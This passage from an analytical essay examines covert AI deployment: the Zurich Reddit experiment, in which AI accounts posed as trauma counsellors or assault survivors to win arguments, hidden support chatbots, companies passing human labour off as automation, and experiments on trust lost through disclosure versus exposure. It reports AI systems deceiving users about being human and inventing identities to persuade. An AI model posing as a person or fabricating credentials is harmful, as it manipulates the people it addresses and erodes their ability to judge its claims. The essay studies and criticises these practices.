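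The baseline is a bigger problem. The team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to humans, so it compared the AI replies with whatever people had happened to write, including comments written in a minute. Each AI reply was also selected from 16 drafts, while a human commenter posts one draft. The team did compare its success rates with those of individual users, and the personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile even among experts. That suggests the AI was very persuasive, but the result is for a system that selects its replies this way.

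Blinding is supposed to keep irrelevant information from the judge, but the accounts also supplied false information. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some claimed to be rape survivors, to work with trauma patients, or to be Black people who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. They used a language model to label the comments, then checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Earlier work they cite found that human commenters on the same forum usually claim no authority of any kind.

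Readers who give extra weight to a trauma counsellor's views on trauma are being sensible, not prejudiced in favour of humans. A test in which an AI falsely claims to be a counsellor therefore doesn't measure how persuasive the AI would be without the lie. An AI that identified itself could not claim to have survived an assault. At least some of the AI's advantage may have come from invented identities, but we can't tell how many deltas were due to them, because Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text of the comments, and the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each one.

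The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and users learned about the experiment from the moderators 40 days later, on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning.

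One prompt published by the team told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent" and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, although the committee had come close to asking the researchers to get their consent.

The team decided not to publish. The abstract still circulates, so the sixfold figure can spread, but outsiders can't reanalyse the 478 observations behind it. The released comments show what the AI wrote, but not how the researchers calculated their persuasion rates. Users also asked how the researchers knew that the accounts they had persuaded belonged to real people, since other accounts on the forum might have been automated too.

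### What happens after the test

Sales, ratings and deltas are convenient to measure because they come within minutes or days of the conversation, but some important effects of AI take longer to appear.

A test that gives each person only one message can't measure the effect of repetition. Morris told Gizmodo that GPT-3's messages were well written but "sort of formulaic", and that he had begun to recognize them. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes the same combination. Someone may find the first templated message touching, but by the twentieth she may feel that she is getting a form letter.

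Debt collection provides a clearer example of a delayed effect. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones at collecting from borrowers who had missed a payment. Handing the calls over to people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss other payments. A study that ended soon after the handover would have missed some of these effects.

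Hidden AI also carries the risk that people will find out, and a blind trial can't measure the effect of that while it is running. If discovery reduces trust, as it did in several of the cases above, a company that keeps its AI hidden because it did well in a blind trial has not accounted for that loss.

The results of covert AI tests sometimes become public, as when Luo and colleagues published their experiment in a marketing journal. But the researchers behind the Reddit experiment withheld their results after the controversy, and Koko had never planned to release any. *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, by Edwards, reports that Morris argued Koko's test was exempt from informed consent because he did not intend to publish it. If researchers can skip consent on condition that they don't publish, the tests that treat people worst will also be the hardest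 to check. That would weaken the best defence of covert testing, which is that it reveals the truth about AI.

### Blinding people who have agreed to it

Blinding doesn't require deception. In a typical blinded drug trial, patients know they may get either the drug or a placebo and agree not to be told which until the end. Koko could have asked its users to join a month-long trial in which a language model wrote some of the replies. They still wouldn't have known which ones.

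Asking for people's consent preserves most of the benefit of a blind test. The main objection is that people who have been warned will start looking for AI, but they are bad at finding it. In the LinkedIn study by Joos and colleagues, readers who were asked to look for AI suspected it in 43% of the AI-altered posts and 22% of the untouched ones. If suspicion lowered a rating by 10 points, the AI text would lose 4.3 points on average and the human text 2.2, so the comparison would be biased by 2.1 points. Openly labelling the AI text would bias it by the full 10.

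A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people who dislike AI may refuse to take part if they are told about it. The AI's advantage in emotional support came mostly from people who wanted AI, so a trial of volunteers would probably overstate how well it works. Researchers can at least report how many people refused and ask them why. A covert trial includes the people who would have refused, but only by overriding the preference that distinguishes them from the volunteers.

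The Zurich team had a fair reason for wanting a natural setting. Most persuasion studies use paid participants who know that researchers are watching, and who may not behave like people arguing on a forum for fun. But the team could have asked the moderators first and invited members to sign up weeks before any AI comments appeared. Many members would have stopped thinking about the study by then. The setting would have been less natural, but the team could have published the results. The university now intends to coordinate with online communities before such studies.

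Some questions require people to have a false belief, at least briefly. Yin and colleagues could not have measured the label effect on its own without giving some people the wrong label. Researchers usually handle this by asking participants to consent to unspecified deception and explaining it afterwards, as Jones, Wong and colleagues did in their study of consistently wrong assistants. Debriefing without earlier consent is a poor substitute, because people learn of the deception only when they can no longer refuse, but it is still better than no debriefing, particularly if they can withdraw their data.

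Debriefing can also improve the experiment. Researchers could ask each person to rate a conversation, reveal that it was with an AI, and then ask for a second rating. The first rating would help estimate the quality difference, and the change between ratings would roughly show how the AI label affects that person's judgment, although people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Koko's first announcement seemed to describe such a result, but Morris never produced the ratings.

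Many deployers don't need a blind test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), who divided 67,056 job applications into three groups: one interviewed by an AI, one interviewed by a human, and one given a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions for both the AI and human groups, yet applicants assigned to the AI received more job offers, and more of them started work and stayed in the short term. Applicants offered the choice had to be told that one interviewer was an AI. An employer that plans to be open about its AI needs to know how applicants do when they know about it, which a hidden trial can't show.

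## How does a hidden phase distort what the public learns about reliability?

A deployer can accurately record how its AI performs during a hidden trial, but the public learns only from the conversations it recognizes as AI. Failures will be overrepresented among these if bad conversations reveal the AI more often than good ones do.

Suppose Maya, the support agent in the earlier example, correctly tells a customer how to reset a password. The customer thinks no more about it, or thinks slightly better of the provider's staff. Another customer asks about a fee and gets the same irrelevant paragraph three times, so he realizes that Maya is software. The AI succeeded once and failed once, but the customers credit the success to a person and blame the failure on AI.

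### Working out the distortion

The size of the distortion depends on how often people recognize the AI after each kind of conversation:

perceived odds of failure = true odds of failure × (recognition rate after failure ÷ recognition rate after success)

The odds of failure are the number of failures per success. The formula comes from counting the conversations people know about. Known failures are all failures multiplied by the share recognized after failure, and known successes are all successes multiplied by the share recognized after success.

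Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maya handles 1,000 chats and fails in 20 of them (2%). Half of the customers in those 20 chats realize she is software, compared with 1% of the rest.

Known failures: 20 × 50% = 10
Known successes: 980 × 1% = 9.8
Perceived failure rate: 10 ÷ 19.8 ≈ 51%

An AI that fails 2% of the time appears to fail about half the time. If the provider cut its failure rate to 1%, it would still appear to fail about 34% of the time.

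A low recognition rate doesn't cause this bias by itself. If 1% of customers recognized Maya whether it failed or succeeded, they would know of 0.2 failures and 9.8 successes on average, which gives the correct failure rate of 2%. They would learn slowly from so few examples, but the examples wouldn't be skewed.

A hidden phase can also make AI look more reliable than it is. Suppose only 5% of failures become known as AI failures, because most errors go unnoticed, while 50% of successes become known because the deployer publicises them. The public then knows of 1 failure and 490 successes, so the perceived failure rate is about 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

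| Recognized after failure | Recognized after success | Known failures | Known successes | Perceived failure rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 1 | 490 | 0.2% |

*The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public discussion of AI to a mistake about aircraft in the Second World War. Analysts proposed reinforcing the places where returning planes had bullet holes, until Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. Similarly, people who watch impressive AI demonstrations don't see the failed attempts.

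Failures make AI look bad only if people notice them and realize AI was responsible. Someone who reads an AI-written explainer about savings accounts may never notice that the interest is wrong. Hidden AI could therefore make the public too distrustful of support chatbots and too trusting of AI-written articles.

### How much more often do failures reveal the AI?

The first illustration used a ratio of 50 between the two recognition rates (50% ÷ 1%), far larger than any ratio found in experiments. In *Interrupting the Chain*, the ratio for false and truthful news items was only 1.3. With that ratio, a true failure rate of 2% would look like 2.6%, a difference that would hardly matter.

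The best evidence that people credit good AI work to humans comes from art. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Most of them then named a favourite. When the favourite was AI-made, 68% of the people who chose it thought a human had made it, compared with 46% of other people who judged the same pictures. The others were therefore 1.7 times as likely to recognize that the pictures were AI-made.

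Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite. Of those, 80% believed a human had made it. Knowing that AI had made it could have improved their opinion of AI art.

The direction of causation is uncertain. People named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have preferred a picture because they already believed a human had made it. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-point higher chance of judging the poem human. This makes it more likely that quality affects who people think made a work, though readers could have guessed the author while they were still reading. A bigger limitation is that not being someone's favourite isn't a failure in the way that a wrong answer about a fee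 is.

A small experiment with wrong answers points the other way. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health. Of those who read the accurate dialogue, 69.7% recognized AI involvement, compared with 48.5% for a moderately pseudoscientific one and 66.7% for a strongly pseudoscientific one. Only 33 students read each dialogue, so these differences could easily be chance. But the students found the pseudoscience much less credible, which suggests people can notice bad advice without taking it as a sign of AI.

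All of these studies asked people whether AI was involved, which limits how large the ratio can be. Recognition after failure can't exceed 100%, so if people recognize AI in about 45% of successes, as in the news experiment, the ratio can't exceed 2.2. In an ordinary support chat, where perhaps 1% of satisfied customers realize they are talking to AI, it could be as high as 100. The small ratios in experiments therefore don't rule out a large one in ordinary life.

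In other settings, nearly everyone recognizes the AI, which leaves almost no room for bias. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew they had talked with a chatbot. Almost 30% of them falsely remembered seeing a label.

The ratio also depends on what gives the AI away. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people who realized their partner on a call was AI mentioned its stiff movements, structured sentences and mirroring of their phrasing. An AI can have all these traits and still give good answers. If people recognize AI mainly by its style, they will recognize its successes about as often as its failures.

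Poor service can also make people suspect AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, used a checklist of counsellor behaviours that might have prompted a client to ask about AI, including formulaic replies, long delays and unanswered questions. A tired human counsellor could do any of these, so people may also blame AI for human failures. Similarly, in the art test, people wrongly attributed human-made pictures to AI 13% of the time when the picture was their favourite and 35% when it wasn't.

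These mistakes would add to the distortion in the first illustration. Suppose human agents handle another 1,000 chats, also with 20 failures, and customers wrongly blame AI for 5 of those failures. Customers would then believe they know of 15 AI failures and 9.8 AI successes, a perceived failure rate of about 60%.

The real cases don't settle whether errors make exposure more likely. Only one of the 14 exposures compared earlier began with an error, but this doesn't show that errors rarely reveal AI, because errors may themselves be rare. If 2% of encounters contain an error, and errors make no difference to exposure, we would expect them to start 2% of exposures. One in 14 is 7%, which is higher, but a single case is hardly evidence either way.

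In support chats, failures probably reveal AI more often than successes do, because customers often find out that an answer was wrong and have a reason to be suspicious. How much more often is unknown.

### Why people may not correct for the missing cases

A biased sample does less harm if people know it is biased and correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people make that correction when the rule behind the bias is completely clear.

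A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. Someone who had guessed "above" saw all the remaining numbers above 100, and saw lower ones only if fewer than three high ones remained.

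In one round, participants whose first number was 150 went on to see 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

A control group saw the same four numbers, plus two 70s in place of the missing ones. Their median answer was 110, which was correct. People who had to infer the missing numbers gave a median answer of 120, halfway between the correct answer and the naive one. Over all eight rounds, their answers were also about halfway between the two.

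Many of the participants behind this average either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Enke had explained how the computer chose the numbers, checked that participants understood the rules, and paid them for accuracy. Practising on six tasks and seeing the right answers didn't help. A reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about them. People also made the error more often when the arithmetic was harder, even though the missing numbers were no harder to work out.

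*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong selection neglect, the economists' term for this error, in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. It made people too optimistic, especially when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid more bad projects and so the outcomes others can see look better. The game resembles a deployer publicising its AI's successes while nobody hears about its failures.

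Customers have a harder task than Enke's participants did, since nobody tells them how many conversations were with AI or which kind is missing. But most people know that companies advertise their successes and that journalists favour disasters, so they may correct for these familiar biases better than for an unfamiliar rule about numbers. The experiments make it plausible that people will fail to correct, but we can't tell from them how large the error will be.

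Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the true failure rate without knowing the recognition rates. Suppose a customer hears about 10 failures and 9.8 successes and suspects that failures are easier to recognize. If people recognize failures 50 times as often as successes, the true failure rate is 2%. If they recognize them only 4 times as often, it is about 20%. She knows that the 51% failure rate among the cases she heard about is too high, but she can't tell whether the assistant is excellent or poor.

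### Learning that the good chats were with AI

Telling people about the AI can restore some of the missing evidence. Suppose a customer knows nothing about the quality of AI support, so she considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it gives an average estimate of 1/2. She then learns that all six of her chats with the provider last year, which went well, were with AI. The standard rule for updating a uniform prior is:

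estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (conversations + 2)

Her estimate should rise from 1/2 to 7/8, since (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 7/8. If she had already recognized the AI in one further chat that failed, her estimate would rise by more, from 1/3 to 7/9.

The same news may rightly lower her opinion of the provider's honesty. Suppose she thought there was an 80% chance that the provider was candid with its customers, and that 10% of candid providers would give their AI a human name and photograph, compared with 60% of the others. Out of 100 such providers, 8 of the 80 candid ones would disguise their AI, and so would 12 of the other 20. That makes 20 providers that disguise their AI, of which 8 are candid, so her confidence in this provider's candour should fall from 80% to 40%.

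Her opinions of the software and the provider have moved in opposite directions, but one can still affect the other. If the provider has also claimed that its AI resolves 95% of questions, she now has less reason to believe it. Her own six chats still count as evidence because she saw that the answers worked. But if she trusted the AI mostly because of the provider's figures, learning about the deception could reasonably lower her trust in the AI's competence too.

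The increase to 7/8 also assumes that the six chats are a fair sample. If the provider had picked six good conversations from a hundred, she would learn very little from them. A similar problem can arise when deployers choose whether to reveal a hidden AI. Ashok Goel told his students about Jill Watson after a successful term, but another team whose assistant had done badly might have quietly retired it. If deployers reveal successes more often than failures, people should be less impressed by each revelation. If an employee had corrected the AI's drafts, the 7/8 would apply to the employee and the AI working together.

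### People doing work sold as AI

Some companies have instead hidden people behind AI, so the AI gets credit for their successes. Hidden AI causes the opposite mistake, in which human staff get credit for what the AI did. Duplex's human callers are a mild example of hidden people. Two American companies relied on people much more heavily, according to allegations or their own admissions.

Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) sued its founder, Albert Saniger, for misleading investors, who had put in more than $42 million. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a human had to get involved, and Saniger allegedly replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. But according to the SEC, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing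 virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger the automation rate was "essentially zero".

Saniger also allegedly made sure that investors' own tests went well. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the purchases, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they were to process promptly. More testing normally helps people judge how much to trust a product, but here each test would have added to an investor's false confidence in the app.

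Federal prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors in a call centre doing work that users believed was automated. It alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the real automation rate, so most employees didn't know the rate either. Nate began using simpler automated "bots" for some orders in autumn 2021. It closed in January 2023, after a news article cast doubt on its AI.

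These are allegations, and Saniger has denied the criminal charges, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (June 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first of its kind to proceed toward trial rather than settle.

Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), people entered every order in the original in-house version. Software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then read the confirmation aloud, so the customer heard a machine. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of the orders.

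Presto nevertheless told investors that its system eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. For that rate, Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. One executive objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Some of the high rates came from units that ran another company's technology, which Presto had presented as its own.

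After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto explained in filings from October to December 2023 how it used people. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation.

Both cases concern what the companies told investors, but ordinary users could have been misled too. Suppose an AI can complete 30 of 100 drive-through orders by itself, and hidden workers complete 65 of the other 70. Customers see 95 orders completed, and if they credit the AI with all of them, they overestimate its reliability by 65 percentage points.

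That may do little harm while the workers remain, since customers still get what they ordered. They are right to rely on the service, even though they misunderstand what makes it work. The harm comes if the company removes the workers to save money, or if a hospital or another restaurant chain buys the AI because it seemed so reliable.

This overtrust doesn't cancel the undertrust that hidden AI can produce. Someone who expects too much of a shopping app and too little of a support chatbot is wrong about both, even if the errors average out in a survey.

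### Other sources of evidence

In the first illustration, people learn about AI only from the hidden deployments they recognize, but most people can also use AI openly. Suppose the same customers also have 100 labelled chats with an equally good AI, and 2 of them fail. Including the 19.8 hidden chats they recognized, they now know of 12 failures in about 120 chats, so the perceived failure rate falls from 51% to 10%. With 1,000 labelled chats, it would fall to about 3%. Widespread open use could almost eliminate the distortion in people's general opinion of AI.

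Experience with openly disclosed AI would do less to correct people's opinion of a particular service than their opinion of AI in general. A customer may know from experience that a general chatbot writes good emails, but she learns little from that about whether her provider's chatbot states the provider's fees correctly. The distortion is likely to last longest where hidden AI does tasks that people rarely see disclosed AI do.

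Stories can make the distortion worse, because people retell failures more eagerly than successes. If customers tell 20 people about each failure and 2 about each success, the odds that a story describes a failure are 10 times the odds that a conversation failed. Cursor's Sam became famous for one wrong answer, which thousands of customers could read about without having had a bad conversation themselves.

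A hidden phase can also keep evidence from the public until it is no longer much use, because deployers replace their models. If the customer learns about her six good chats a year later, the provider may already be using a different model. She might reasonably count each old chat as half a new one, which would raise her estimate from 1/2 to 4/5 instead of 7/8. Old failures should count for less too, but people may not know that the model has changed, especially if the deployer never told them it was using one.

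The most important unknown is still the recognition rate after each kind of conversation, which no published study seems to have measured in a live service. *REALITYTEST* comes close, but it classifies people's reports of uncertainty by setting, the deployer's intent and the stakes, not by whether the service had worked.

A deployer could fairly easily measure whether customers are getting a fair picture of its AI. It could pick 500 chats that the AI had resolved and 500 that it had not, ask all of those customers the same neutral question about whom they thought they had been talking to, and tell them the truth afterwards. But a company that still wants to hide its AI is unlikely to run this survey, because it would reveal the AI to 1,000 customers.

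## Is being found out worse than disclosing at the start?

In the few experiments that have compared the two, deployers lost more trust when their AI was found out than when they disclosed it at the start. But disclosure often lowers trust too, and a deployer that hides its AI may never be caught. If exposure is unlikely enough, a deployer that cares only about being trusted does better by hiding its AI.

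### The disclosure penalty

The broadest evidence that disclosure lowers trust comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The experiments compared people and firms that disclosed using AI with ones that did not, and disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

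These percentages probably compare average ratings. If so, a 16% fall doesn't mean that 16% of the students stopped trusting the professor. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 falls from 5 to 4.2, it falls by 16%, but its distance from the bottom of the scale falls by 20%.

The penalty appeared in many kinds of work. *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* (Schilke and Reimann, EGADE Business School) mentions routine emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design. The people judging the work included legal analysts and hiring managers. Those who liked technology or thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but those who often used AI were no more forgiving than others.

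Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wordings, telling some participants that AI had only proofread the work and others that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Ober reports that trust fell in all cases. According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. If people already knew, disclosure may have lowered trust partly by drawing their attention to the AI.

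In the grading experiment, students trusted a teacher less for grading with AI than for using a teaching assistant, according to *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025)*, an academic's notes on the paper (Glessmer, 2025). The students were therefore not objecting only to delegation. This bears on the earlier question of whether people would mind a hidden human as much as a hidden AI.

Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted a person who used AI for a task even less than they trusted an AI that did the same task alone. If people were worried only about the AI's mistakes, a person's involvement should have reassured them. Schilke and Reimann argue that a person who gives their job to an AI breaks expectations, while an AI doing its own job does not.

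### Why people trust the user less

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) tested three possible reasons for the penalty. People may think that the job isn't normally done with AI (low typicality), that the user isn't putting in the effort (low commitment), or that the work doesn't reflect the user's own judgment (low authenticity).

In the study, 130 Americans first imagined an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and in written explanations they called it unusual, lazy or insincere. However, the questions steered them towards these answers. One question defined "moral legitimacy" as whether someone's actions are "the right things to do and sincere", so unsurprisingly the answers were largely about sincerity. The other 54 had no concerns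 and skipped these questions, so the study can't show why many people don't mind.

The second study was an experiment in which 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure, 15% lower than the 2.81 without it. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.8 points. Disclosure also made the director seem less typical, less committed and less authentic.

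People expect somebody to have put thought into a dismissal letter, as they did with Vanderbilt's condolence email. The experiment didn't test a letter drafted by a human assistant, so we can't tell how much of the penalty was for using AI and how much was for the sender not writing the letter himself.

Schilke and Reimann think the three judgments happen in order. People first see using AI as unusual, which leads them to question the person's commitment and authenticity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes routine, because fewer people will have those doubts. But they measured the three judgments without varying any of them separately, so, as they acknowledge, they can't establish the order.

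Their data can also be read less hopefully. When they analysed the three judgments together, typicality had almost no link to trust beyond what commitment and authenticity already explained. This is consistent with the order they propose, but also with the possibility that people care about effort and sincerity, and will still care when everyone uses AI.

A Japanese study suggests that how much trust an author loses when AI use is disclosed depends on the kind of text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people to read texts and rate each author. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to rate the author again. Trust fell further when the stated share was larger. On a seven-point scale, it also fell about a third of a point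 further for personal messages such as thank-you letters than for factual texts such as encyclopedia entries.

Ratings of the author's competence, by contrast, fell less for the personal messages. Readers could apparently accept that someone who used AI for a letter to a friend in hospital was capable, while doubting that the person meant it. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter that was supposedly only 10% AI-written. AI had actually written all the texts, with light corrections by a person, so readers were reacting to the stated share of AI use and not to any difference in the writing.

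Nakano and colleagues also found that readers who rated their own understanding of AI highly were more forgiving. This is compatible with the finding that frequent users were no more forgiving, since someone can use a chatbot every day without thinking they understand it well.

### News, political messages and advertising

The effect of labelling news is less consistent. Labelling a story "AI-generated" made people trust it 7 to 14 percentage points less in two 2022 experiments with more than 4,000 participants, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. In a later experiment, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers gave 1,483 people AI-generated news articles, some with a label and some with a list of the AI's sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers trusted the labelled articles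 less but didn't think them less accurate or fair.

Other experiments have found no penalty for disclosing AI use. Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, gave 997 people news stories with different bylines. In preliminary results, readers did not find stories credited to AI, or to AI and a human, significantly less credible or useful than stories credited to a human. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-generated made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels.

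These results are easier to reconcile if we separate trust in a source from agreement with an argument. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes for herself, whoever wrote it, but she has to rely on the source for a report of a fire in another city.

In advertising research, people also judge the work separately from its maker. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews one study in which people rated AI-made ads above human-made ones, though disclosure narrowed the gap. In another study, readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when they knew its creator had used AI, but they thought the creator was less qualified and had made less effort. Customers could therefore still like an ad after a firm discloses that it used AI, even if the disclosure lowers investors' trust in the firm, as it did in Schilke and Reimann's experiment.

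The evidence is also mixed on whether careful wording helps. Schilke and Reimann's gentler wordings did not help, and Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". But Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found "AI-assisted" messages more credible than "AI-generated" ones. Long and colleagues also cite research on news headlines in which the penalty disappeared once people read an explanation that AI had played only a limited role. Without that explanation, most readers assumed that AI had done everything. A sentence or two explaining what the AI did may therefore work better than a milder verb, though probably not for an apology letter.

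Most of these experiments ask people for a single judgment, often about a stranger in an imagined situation. This could exaggerate the penalty, because the use of AI may be one of the few things participants know about the person. Students who have had a good teacher for a year have much better evidence for judging that teacher. Imagined situations could also understate the penalty, because they have no real consequences, such as warehouse workers losing their jobs. In Tannenbaum's trial on real websites, an openly labelled AI did about as well as human sales staff, though visitors who disliked AI may never have opened the chat.

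### Finding out afterwards

Schilke and Reimann also tested how being exposed for using AI affects trust. "Trust drops even further if somebody else exposes you," Schilke told Ober. In their University of Arizona essay, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they warn that hiding AI use may be worse than the use itself and say that being upfront may be the better policy.

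Few other experiments have compared disclosure with exposure. In the most informative one, Long and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some participants saw no mention of AI, some saw a statement that the CDC had not used it, and others saw a label saying that AI had edited or generated the posts. The last group saw no label, but after reading all four posts they learned of news reports that the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

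Participants rated the CDC's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Compared with people who never heard that AI was involved, those who saw a label from the start gave ratings only 0.01 points lower, while those who found out afterwards gave ratings 0.51 points lower. The group that found out afterwards also thought the CDC was less transparent than the labelled group did. But the label didn't clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than saying nothing did.

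The label did lower the credibility of the posts themselves, by 0.18 points. Readers also learned less from labelled posts. The loss is smaller than the "17% less information" that Long and colleagues describe, because the 17% seems to be a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall, and lowering the odds by 17% from there would leave about 76%.

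The exposed group rated the posts and answered the questions before the reveal, so the reveal could not have affected how well the posts worked. An agency that mainly wants people to learn the symptoms of strep throat might be tempted to hide its use of AI, but one that needs people to believe it in the next epidemic has a good reason to disclose it.

In Long's news experiment, participants who learned only later that AI use had been concealed rated both the content and its source lower, even though AI bylines at the start had no significant effect. These preliminary results suggest that learning of the concealment can also change what people think of something they have already read.

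Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied relationships that developed over a week rather than reactions to four posts. They had 22 people exchange messages with two partners, both of whom the participants believed to be human. One was an AI, and participants trusted it more than the human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. One person wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

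The researchers reported only trust measured before the reveal, so the study can't show how much trust participants lost. Participants also may not have known all along, even though so many could identify the AI afterwards. Gressel and colleagues suspect hindsight bias, in which oddities that people had explained away look like obvious clues once they know the answer. Users who find out that they were dealing with an AI may therefore blame themselves for missing clues that were not obvious at the time.

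In the sales calls described earlier, the company also told some customers late that they were talking to a bot, but the customers didn't find out on their own, and the researchers reported purchases instead of trust. The before-and-after test suggested earlier, with separate ratings of the AI and its deployer, is still missing. A test of being found out after a false denial would also be useful, since Long and colleagues had one group read a denial but never told them it was false.

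### When hiding AI pays

A deployer that discloses its AI pays the disclosure penalty for certain, while one that hides its AI pays the larger exposure penalty only if people find out. Call the disclosure penalty D, the exposure penalty E and the probability of exposure p. Then:

expected loss from hiding = p × E
loss from disclosing = D

Hiding costs less trust on average when p × E is smaller than D, or equivalently when p is smaller than D ÷ E.

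A hypothetical bank would lose 10 points of trust, on a 100-point scale, by disclosing its AI and 30 points if someone exposed it. Disclosing loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is above 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. If the chance is 50%, the bank would lose an average of 15 points by hiding the AI, so it should disclose. If the AI improves and becomes harder to detect, lowering the chance to 20%, the average loss from hiding it falls to 6 points. The bank then does better by keeping quiet, even though customers' attitudes have not changed.

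This can make things worse overall, because the bank doesn't bear all the harm from its own exposure. Suppose other banks also lose 30 points in total with each exposure, because their customers start to wonder about them too, but lose nothing when a bank discloses.

| Chance of exposure | The bank's expected loss from hiding | Expected loss from hiding, all banks | Loss from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
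| 50% | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 10 |

At 20%, the bank loses 4 points less by hiding its AI than by disclosing it, but banks as a whole lose 2 points more. At 10%, even banks as a whole lose less from hiding. However, a bank can keep trust it doesn't deserve, and the table doesn't include the harm to customers who rely on advice they would have checked if they had known its source.

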